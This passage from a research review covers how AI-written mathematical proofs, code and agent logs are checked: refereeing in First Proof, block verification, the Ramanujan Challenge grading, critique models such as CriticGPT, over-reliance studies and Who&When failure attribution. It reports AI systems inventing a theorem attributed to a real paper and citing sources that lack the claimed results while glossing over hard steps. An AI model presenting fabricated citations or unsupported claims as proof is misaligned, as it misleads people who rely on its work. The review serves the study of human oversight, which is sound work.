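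Existing process reward models had trouble with such solutions. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on solutions with right answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B marked 98% of solutions as correct when every step was sound, but only 88% when the solution contained a mistake that was later repaired. For the Math-Shepherd model, the rate fell from 79% to 27%. Some of these rejections are appropriate, because a model trained to find the first error should flag step 5 in the example above.

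*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* proposes having a language model look for continuations that fix an earlier step and count them as failures for that step, so that these repairs don't inflate Monte Carlo labels. When Yang and colleagues had two different models produce the continuations, the resulting labels matched on 79% of steps overall and on a smaller share in longer solutions.

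They instead had OpenAI's o1 label each step under the two rules, and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 1.7 million samples. The model had an F1 score of 0.828 for judging steps on their own test set, compared with 0.768 for the best existing model. The test labels follow the same two rules, which gives their model an advantage. Human annotators approved 96.3% of o1's labels, but they saw its verdicts and explanations first, so their judgments were not independent. Both o1 and the annotators also had the correct answer, and the physics study suggests that such labels may miss errors in solutions that reach it.

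With the same solutions, training on labels for every step gave somewhat better results than training only on labels up to the first error. When the researchers added solutions to the first-error set until both sets had the same number of labels, the two methods performed about equally on the MATH problems, though labeling every step kept a small advantage on a harder competition.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, labeled long solutions by section instead of by step. Annotators with graduate degrees marked whether each section was correct, whether it was useful, whether it changed strategy and whether it reflected on earlier work. About 68% of the reflections did not lead to the right answer, so a phrase like "wait, let me check" is poor evidence that a model has fixed an error. In step 8 of the running example,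 for instance, the model checks the incorrect division by repeating it.

Guidelines also differ on when exploration becomes an error. Yeadon and colleagues count a false claim as an error even when it is made while exploring. *TrajAudit* (2026), which labels the logs of coding agents, marks a step as an error only once the agent "has settled on a flawed direction", so incorrect hypotheses it tried earlier don't count. Two annotators could therefore label the same text differently while each correctly following their own guidelines.

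Exploratory reasoning can fail without any false statement, for example when a model abandons an approach that would have worked. To judge this, a reader has to know what the model had established by then and whether a solution was still reachable. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tracks both. A language model classifies each step, for example as deriving a result, making an assumption or rejecting one. Ordinary software then places the step in a tree, where every assumption opens a new branch, and checks whether the step's branch can still lead to a correct solution.

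In one logic puzzle, the solution splits into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it drops Case 2, which could still have succeeded, and at step 90 it contradicts the assumption behind Case 1. It correctly rejects Case 1 at step 112 and leaves it at step 113. A process reward model missed the contradiction at step 90 and wrongly flagged the rejection at step 112. Judging step 90 requires remembering an assumption made 24 steps earlier.

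Four researchers in language processing reviewed a sample of ARBOR's flags and confirmed 110 of the 176 on which they reached a decision. They confirmed 27 of 34 flags for derivations that did not follow from earlier results, but only 14 of 44 for abandoning a workable approach. By contrast, they confirmed only 4 of 43 error flags from the process reward model. Only one person read each flag, so the study doesn't show how often two reviewers would agree.

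The reviewers could not always tell from the text alone whether an abandoned approach was still workable. They initially left 11 such cases undecided among those flagged by ARBOR or a simpler method. When the researchers showed them the software's record of each branch and its verdict, they settled nine, agreeing with the software on seven. Those seven are weak confirmation, because the reviewers had seen the verdict they were supposed to check. The software can reach such verdicts only because it works on puzzles and planning tasks with a limited number of possibilities and answers it can verify. Li and colleagues say that mathematical proofs and most agent work fall outside its scope, so a reader of those would have to judge whether an abandoned approach could have worked.

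## Expert referees on research-level AI proofs

Research mathematics has no official solutions, so specialists called referees check proofs before a journal accepts a paper. Even specialists do not always agree on whether a human-written proof is valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus, and their verdicts differed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The mathematics was far below their level, so much of the disagreement probably came from different standards for what a proof may leave out.

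Whether mathematicians agree that a proof is valid also depends on the type of argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed 94 mathematicians five arguments and found a strong consensus that the ones using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a computer-assisted proof and a visual one. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted the computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted the visual one.

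People who agree on the verdict may also have different reasons for it. Weber (2008) describes a study in which 13 mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of them for legitimate mathematical reasons. Counting only verdicts would have credited all six.

### First Proof's second batch

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. They left the first batch of solutions, in February 2026, to informal discussion, and some were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) organized formal refereeing, which they describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each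 with a proof of at most eight pages. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that university teams had built on public models. A technical fault kept one system from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions.

Thirty specialists agreed to referee, three for each problem. The editors assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked, and replaced the systems' names with animal names. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They could ask each other clarifying mathematical questions but had to make their own judgments. Howlett (2026) points out in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that a typical mathematics proof spends half a year or more in review. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Howlett that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

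Each solution received one of four ratings:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to tell the rating categories apart. For a proof with an error or a gap, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician with the right background had fixed it. If the referee would be confident enough not to need to review the fix, the rating was minor revisions. Otherwise it was major revisions. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. Whether a proof passed therefore depended on how hard the referee expected the repair to be, as well as on whether there was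 an error.

The editors read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict. They rated 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two categories.

### Where the referees disagreed

The two referees disagreed about a proof in computability theory, though both considered it correct. One asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other rated it essentially flawless. A passage in the middle described the strategy in a misleading and possibly false way, but the proof didn't depend on it. The editors settled on minor revisions. An annotator with strict instructions to label the first false statement might have marked the misleading passage as the error.

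A more serious dispute arose over a proof about matroids, structures that generalize linear independence. The proof claimed that one of its equations described a certain kind of nested family, but of the two sources it cited for this, one covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees agreed on which step was flawed and why. They thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time on ideas for proving it, but they debated whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection. The editors chose rejection. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, a plausible but unsupported claim counted as an error only if it was false, so an annotator there might have accepted the step.

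In other cases the referees agreed on the rating but described the problems differently. Two of them asked for major revisions to a proof about von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators. One estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix everything, and complained that few people could understand the text. The other named specific gaps, including a missing part of a definition. Referees' objections can also be mistaken. One referee found a step in a geometry proof unclear, but it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

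All three referees found the same flaw in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to another geometry problem. The solution attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved.

Abouzaid and colleagues did not calculate how often two referees named the same error, but agreement on which proofs failed seems to have been very high. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) later examined solutions by three of the four systems, looking for those on which every referee agreed, and found 13 that all their referees had failed. The editors had sent back or rejected exactly 13 solutions by those systems, so no referee can have passed any of them. Many of these verdicts were easy, since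 several solutions were openly incomplete or proved a weaker statement than the one asked for. The referees also worked in the same place and could talk to each other, so their judgments were less independent than those of annotators working alone.

### A result that holds almost everywhere

One of the rejected proofs contains an error that, according to the editors, a non-expert would have trouble isolating. The problem concerns a quantity that spreads along an interval like heat, while random noise disturbs it and an extra term pushes it wherever it equals zero. The task was to prove or disprove that this process has at most one invariant distribution, which is a probability distribution over states that stays the same as time passes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro argued as follows:

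1. It constructed an invariant distribution, which we can call μ. This part is correct, although the result was already known.
2. To rule out any others, it needed a property called absolute continuity. From every starting state, the distribution of later states must give probability zero to any set that has probability zero under μ. The solution itself described this as the "key point".
3. It cited a published result for this property. That result covers almost every starting state, meaning all of them except a set with probability zero under μ. The solution cited it as covering every starting state.
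4. It concluded that μ is the only invariant distribution.

The proof fails at step 3, and a toy process shows why it matters whether a property holds from every starting point or only from almost every one. Suppose a particle on the interval from 0 to 1 jumps to a uniformly random point every second, unless it is exactly at 0, where it stays forever. The uniform distribution is invariant, and the property holds from every starting point except 0. That exception has probability zero under the uniform distribution, but it allows a second invariant distribution, in which the particle is always at 0. In the research problem, a second invariant distribution could likewise lie entirely on the exceptional states, and the argument would not rule it out.

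The conclusion happened to be true. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly uses the same OpenAI model, proved a property of this kind directly. It first derived a new estimate for the effect of the irregular extra term, the difficult part of the work, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had not done. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

### Where a checker should look

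Abouzaid and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in the referee reports. AI solutions tended to explain routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult steps, either by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing papers that do not contain the claimed result. Even a correct proof in combinatorics explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the matroid problem covered the easy material at length, then gave one vague paragraph where the crucial argument should have been. Two rejected solutions to a probability problem relied on lemmas that the cited sources do not appear to contain, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of these lemmas.

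A checker who gives every line the same attention will therefore spend most of the time where errors are least likely. It may be better to first ask what makes the problem hard, find the step that deals with it, and compare the exact conditions of any result cited there with the way the proof uses it. First Proof offers some support for this approach, because the problems' authors had to describe the difficulty before seeing any AI solutions. For the heat problem, they wrote that the extra term was too irregular for the classical uniqueness proofs. For the matroid problem, they thought the final verification was the most likely point of failure. But it is still only an impression that errors cluster at the hard step, because nobody counted them by location and referees who expect trouble there will also look harder there.

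Searching for suspicious phrases is only a partial substitute for this expertise. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written for three problems from the first batch. They judged that every proof relied on at least one important claim it did not justify. They then had a program search for phrases such as "fundamental result" and "standard argument", and a language model judge whether each sentence it found covered up a gap. This method caught the problem in four of the eight proofs, with no false alarms among the confirmed cases. The other four mostly applied a real theorem or formula in a setting where it does not hold, without any telltale phrase. The error in the heat problem was of this kind.

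### Checking the refereed proofs by machine

Barkallah and colleagues, who include one of First Proof's organizers, tested whether a model could find the errors that the referees had reported. Their benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, contains the 13 flawed proofs and three that every referee had rated essentially flawless. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' objections into 24 distinct errors, each with the relevant passage and a description of the fault. A checker must identify what is wrong to get credit, whereas in ProcessBench and Hard2Verify it only has to identify the step.

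Their method, block verification, works in four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, under instructions not to repair anything. Each module has its own assumptions, conclusion and proof.
2. The model checks each module separately, taking the results that the module relies on as given.
3. A further call to the model reviews the objections, drops trivial ones and matches the rest to the original text.
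4. The researchers can repeat the process and pool the errors found.

In one olympiad proof, for instance, an early result showed that a set S could not contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The mismatch is easier to notice when the earlier result is right beside the proof that uses it than when it is several pages away.

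A single run of block verification with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors the referees had identified in the proofs, or about 16 of 24. The same model found 54%, or about 13, when it read each proof as a whole. With both methods, about three quarters of the model's objections matched an error the referees had identified. Pooling several runs raised the share found by block verification to 71%, but barely raised the share found by reading whole proofs.

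A difference of about three errors is small. The test also leaves out every proof that needed minor revisions, which are the ones where a checker has to decide whether a defect matters. GPT-5.5 checked the proofs, compiled the list of errors and scored the answers, and a version of it had written most of the proofs. Some of the objections that matched nothing on the list may have been right, since a referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the others.

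The researchers also tried the method with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later acknowledged. After eight runs, both block verification and direct reading had missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

### Grading the Ramanujan Challenge

The Ramanujan Challenge, a public competition in number theory, shows how quickly AI-assisted proofs can exceed what the available referees can check. It posed ten problems, most of them about formulas for constants such as π. The organizers had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. In July and August 2026, participants sent in 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the team built to help grade them. It runs the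 code, has a model summarize the written proof and the code separately, and lists any conflicts between the two summaries.

To test the system, the researchers had three models grade 137 submissions to the eight solved problems, with and without its help. The possible grades were correct, partial and major issues. The table combines the three models' results.

| Measure | Written proofs, model alone | Written proofs, with system | Code, model alone | Code, with system |
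|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human grade | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Flawed work graded correct, share of all grades | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The system clearly improved the models' grading of code. Without it, they had agreed with the human graders no more often than if they had answered "partial" every time. On written proofs, the system only made the models stricter, so they accepted fewer flawed proofs but marked down 35.8% of correct ones, up from 28.4%.

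The human grades are weaker evidence than First Proof's. Only one person graded each part of a submission, so there is no measure of how often two experts would agree. The graders had also read AI-written summaries that listed possible problems, and could ask an AI assistant about gaps in an argument. They examined the proofs and code in full, but their grades may still be biased toward what the models had flagged.

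### A sign error and 17 million lines of Lean

Referees could hardly have kept up with the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. First Proof's 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about 1.5 days of expert time per solution. At that rate, refereeing OpenAI's manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert time. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Lean would have rejected the faulty line in a faithful translation of the argument, but none of the three came with Lean code.

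Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, shows what complete formal checking can do. Nobody could have refereed its 17 million lines in the usual way, because reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. Software checked every line, and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, ran further computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These confirmed the proof, a generalization to a related family of functions, and a later version with only 76,000 lines.

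Such a check settles whether the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms. It applies the same standard to every line, so a vague paragraph at the hardest step would not pass. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions behind it and any extra assumptions, but these are much shorter than the proof.

That reading still takes expertise. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every zero of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If someone wrote a formal version that mistakenly covered only points with real part greater than 1, the statement would be trivially true, because the zeta function has no zeros there, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. A wrong definition of the zeta function could cause a similar problem, even if the statement itself looked right.

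Extra assumptions are easier to find. A Lean author can declare a claim to be an axiom or mark a missing proof with the word "sorry", and software can search for both. In the Ramanujan Challenge, the human graders judged the code correct in none of the submissions whose Lean files contained such devices, compared with 58% of the other Lean submissions.

One submission gave a complete and correct Lean proof of one of the challenge's two open conjectures. Three others included Lean code for the same conjecture. One of these proved only partial results, and the other two had major issues and did not formalize the conjecture's statement. Lean cannot flag this omission as a failing line, so an expert has to compare the formal statement with the conjecture.

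## Critique models as help for human reviewers

A referee has to find a flaw before judging how serious it is, and in a long proof the flaw could be in many places. A critique model can suggest where to look. Researchers have tested whether people catch more errors with these suggestions and how often the suggestions mislead them.

### Searching for a flaw and checking a claim

Critiques may help reviewers because checking one specific claim takes less work than searching for an error. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of code, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. It also describes a logic puzzle in which a model has to set nine variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions all hold. A reviewer who doubts the answer has to go through the conditions until one fails. If a critique points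 to the condition "g is false, or f is true, or a is true", the reviewer can see within seconds that it fails, because the model set g to true and both f and a to false.

Saunders and colleagues explain how critique models help reviewers through an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require. People who can only recognize a good answer when they see one can train models on problems whose answers are easy to check. With a critique model, they can also train models to give answers to which nobody can find a valid objection. They then only have to judge one objection at a time, rather than the whole answer.

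Critiques help reviewers only if people can tell a valid critique from a false one and the model can put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Some critiques are also as hard to judge as the original answer. An objection to a climate plan, for instance, may depend on a complex economic question. And if the model finds nothing, the reader still has to search for errors without its help.

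### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help people review short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The reviewers were paid contractors fluent in English. A model wrote some of the summaries and other contractors wrote the rest, including some that were deliberately misleading. In each misleading summary, the contractor planted a serious flaw that was hard to spot and wrote down what it was. One reviewer criticized each summary without help, while another also saw up to eight model-written critiques and could accept, edit or ignore them.

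The contractors who had planted the flaws checked whether reviewers found them and judged whether the other critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Help made a clear difference, though the figures in the first row each have a standard error of 5 points. Assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but assisted reviewers submitted more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. They also took slightly longer because they had more to write.

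Reviewers found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries when they had its critiques and in 54% when they did not. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the researchers acknowledge that some were nitpicks. The experiment did not test the model working alone, but in a separate comparison, people rated its critiques as helpful less often than human critiques.

Across all the summaries, assisted reviewers submitted about 50% more critiques than unassisted ones. They accepted about as many model critiques as the unassisted reviewers wrote in total, so they must have written only about half as many themselves. The model may have already made the points they would have made, or they may have searched less.

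Contractors who compared critiques by helpfulness agreed about 75% of the time. If chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.5.

The model also seemed to detect flaws that it did not explain. The researchers had it choose the better of two summaries, either by its own estimate of whether each had a flaw or by how severe people considered its critiques. Its estimates led to better choices, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. This may be because, as the researchers suggest, a model can recognize a careless writer's style without being able to identify the mistake, which leaves a reader with a suspicion they can't check.

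### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested critiques of Python code that ChatGPT had written. The critique model, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4-family model that quotes passages from the code and comments on them. The reviewers were contractors who also produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

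CriticGPT learned mostly from bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug. In one example, the original code creates n separate empty lists. The edited version creates n references to the same list, so changing one changes them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code and makes the bug harder if the critic finds it too easily. The aim was for the critic to miss it in at least one of three attempts.
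4. The contractor ranks three model critiques and the description from step 2. They also rate whether each critique mentions the bug, misses other serious problems, or includes nitpicks or "hallucinated" bugs, which do not exist.
5. The researchers train a reward model to predict the rankings, then use it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

A known bug makes critiques easier to rank. Without one, contractors may struggle to judge an obscure claim, or may overlook a problem that every critique missed. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

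Longer critiques caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff by searching 28 candidate critiques of each program for the one with the highest score, which was the reward model's rating plus a bonus for each passage the critique flagged. Suppose one critique is rated 2.0 and flags two passages, while a longer one is rated 1.4 and flags five. The shorter critique scores higher with a bonus of 0.1 per passage (2.2 to 1.9), but the longer one scores higher with a bonus of 0.3 (2.9 to 2.6). The standard setting produced about four flagged passages per program, but the researchers did not know which balance of bugs caught and false alarms would be best for training.

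### What CriticGPT added to human review

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, each working alone, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues note that there are surely better reviewers than these contractors.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique were much more thorough than unassisted contractors and about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT but more than unassisted contractors. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. On bugs that a person had originally caught in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred assisted critiques to unassisted ones in 60.4% of cases, and CriticGPT's own critiques to unassisted ones in 62.8%. So the contractors contributed mainly by removing false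 alarms.

CriticGPT reviewed a program that was meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir" and that checked whether a file's path began with those characters. It pointed out that a folder with a name that starts the same way would also pass, which a reviewer can confirm by trying "/safedir2". But it also warned that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, and the researchers say it overstated the program's other issues. OpenAI says in its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that contractors sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated bugs.

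Raters agreed much more closely on whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than on whether it was thorough or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, especially when they had no reference bug. Their agreement about the inserted bug involved recognizing it from a description, which is easier than finding it. How often contractors caught a bug someone else had inserted better tests whether two people locate the same error, and they caught these bugs less often than the models did.

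The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly without code, that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second person found a serious fault in 6% of answers. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to.

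Critiques did not significantly help contractors on harder problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming competition problem was correct. They saw an early critic's comments on both solutions but could not run the code. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task, because finding correct solutions had taken many attempts and each critique came from only one attempt.

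Nearly all of this work used short programs with bugs that a reviewer could point to in one place. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain. OpenAI lists such errors as a problem for future work and adds that even an expert helped by a model may be unable to evaluate an extremely complex answer.

### Where code reviewers look

In a controlled experiment outside OpenAI, model reviews drew developers' attention to particular places in the code but did not increase the number of serious problems they found. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience and inserted 48 issues, from duplicated code to faulty logic, into 12 small programs. The developers produced 72 reviews under three conditions: without help, with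 a review by GPT-4, or with a complete list of the inserted issues. The researchers wrote the complete list themselves, using GPT-4 only to rephrase it, but told the developers that a model had generated it.

Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. With its help, they found more low-severity issues than developers working alone, but not more high-severity ones. Developers working alone commented on many different parts of the code, while those given either kind of review concentrated on the parts it mentioned. Neither kind of review saved time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code, and neither made them more confident in their own reviews.

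This supports the worry that reviewers stop searching once they have a list. The narrower search may explain why GPT-4's comments did not increase the number of serious problems found, although 72 reviews may be too few to reveal a moderate benefit. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests newer code review agents, still cites findings like these as a reason not to trust model reviews too much. The field study *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) also found no consistent time saving. Developers took longer overall to close proposed changes with an automated reviewer, perhaps because they were fixing what it flagged.

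OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use that can read a whole code repository and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers will bypass a noisy tool. They estimate the value of a comment as follows:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

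Suppose a critique model's comment about a bug has an 80% chance of being right, takes 5 minutes to check, and wastes another 10 minutes if it is wrong. If missing the bug would waste an hour, the comment saves 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes on average. If missing the bug would waste only 5 minutes, the comment saves 4 − 5 − 2 = −3 minutes on average, so even a comment that is probably correct can waste a reviewer's time.

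Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments. This suggests the comments were useful, but it does not measure their accuracy, because developers can act on a false comment or ignore a true one. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could start treating a review without objections as a guarantee of safety.

### When the model is wrong

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because gains on cases the model gets right can outweigh losses on cases it gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports these cases separately for 122 low-confidence questions, the kind for which human judgment is most needed. One form of model help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. On the other 76, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.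 When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found more favorable results. It concerns court rulings against people who fail to respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked legal requirements with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, and its correct recommendations improved their accuracy more than its wrong ones reduced it. However, the assistant alone was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, so accepting all its recommendations would also have raised their accuracy.

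Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, want researchers to test whether an oversight method does better than deferring to the model. They also reanalyzed data from earlier work that had reached more optimistic conclusions about simple forms of help. The human reviewers in that earlier work knew things that the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

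In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters tended to over-rely on a model's verdict when they also saw its evidence and reasoning, or its confidence, but there was no sign of this when they saw the verdict alone. A critique usually combines a verdict with reasoning, so the reasoning that lets a reader check a claim can also make a wrong claim more convincing. Showing raters two outputs with opposing verdicts seemed to reduce over-reliance.

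Reviewers who read the same critique may also agree for the wrong reason. In a very small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a machine learning paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range may reflect the critique's influence more than a shared view of the paper.

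### Experts reading flawed arguments

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured how well unassisted experts judge long, persuasive answers by models. The experts decided whether an answer, or each sentence of it, was sound and described any errors. The last column shows how often their description of an error matched the reference, as judged by a language model.

| Material | Correct verdict | Same error described |
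|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Legal arguments, by sentence | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Surgical arguments, by sentence | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 92.2% | 59.6% |

The surgical figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians, and the others from individual experts. The sentence-level rows leave out sentences that only one of the original reviewers had flagged, which makes the task easier. The two original reviewers flagged 1,077 sentences between them in the surgical arguments, but both flagged only 598 of these (56%).

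GPT-4 tended to get these medical questions wrong. Clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. The clinician in the table accepted 91.9% of the sound answers but also 55.6% of the flawed ones. For the later questions, the researchers told clinicians that the model did badly on them. One clinician, who had reviewed every question, then agreed with the model less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the official answers more often. The warning made no significant difference to the other clinicians.

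The arguments about code come closest to testing how well people can check critiques. Programmers first decided for themselves whether a program worked, then read one model-written argument that it did and another that it did not. They were good at recognizing which arguments had the wrong verdict. Forming their own judgment first, which a reviewer who starts from a critique does not do, may have helped them avoid being misled. Similarly, the physics monitors located errors more accurately when they gave a first verdict without the answer.

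Programmers had much more trouble with arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Their descriptions of the flaws matched the reference only 26.4% of the time, though Recchia and colleagues say the task may be ambiguous even for skilled programmers. In 323 of 648 cases, programmers found a problem in the GPT-4 argument that reached the correct verdict. A reviewer can therefore correctly accept a critique's conclusion that a program is broken and still look for the bug in the wrong place.

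## Who&When: finding the responsible agent and step

Many AI systems divide a task among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. One agent might plan the work, another search the web and another write code. When such a system fails, a developer needs to know which agent to fix and which step went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) called this problem failure attribution in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and built a dataset for it, Who&When.

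The dataset contains logs of 184 failed runs by 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, each a team of GPT-4o agents built for one question, and each has one log of 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of practical questions that usually require web research or other tools. Each log is labeled with the responsible agent, the decisive error and a short explanation.

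### When one correction would have changed the outcome

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error by what would have happened without it. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps as they were and let the later steps follow from the change. Call the new run τ′(i, t). The mistake is decisive if

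Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the label goes to the one with the smallest t.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes a 49-step customer service log in which the decisive error differs from the first error. A simulated customer wants to change a flight reservation and has $200 to spend on extras.

- Step 9: The agent searches for flights without applying the departure hours the customer asked for. The next turn still produces a suitable flight.
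- Step 13: The agent leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations.
- Step 25: The agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, for $152. The airline's policy requires the same cabin for all flights in a reservation.
- Steps 27 to 43: The booking system charges business fares for both flights and the payment fails. The agent keeps trying to pay, then hands the customer over to a person.

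Correcting step 9 would leave the customer with the same flights and probably lead to the same offer. Correcting step 13 would not prevent the offer either. If the agent had explained at step 25 that a partial upgrade was impossible, it could have avoided the failed payments. So although the first error is at step 9, the decisive error is at step 25, which the human annotators also chose.

This result depends on how the definition is interpreted. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means the agent makes no further mistakes, correcting step 9 would also make the run succeed, because the agent would no longer make the bad offer at step 25. The first error would then nearly always be the decisive one. The first and decisive errors differ only if the later steps change no more than the correction requires,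 so an annotator has to imagine how the agents would have continued.

### How three experts labeled the logs

The annotators' guideline differs from the formula, which selects the earliest decisive mistake. Annotators were to choose the responsible agent first and then one of that agent's steps. If several agents had made mistakes, annotators were to choose the one with the most serious mistake. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent. The guideline allowed "some subjectivity". Nobody tested the labels by rerunning a corrected log.

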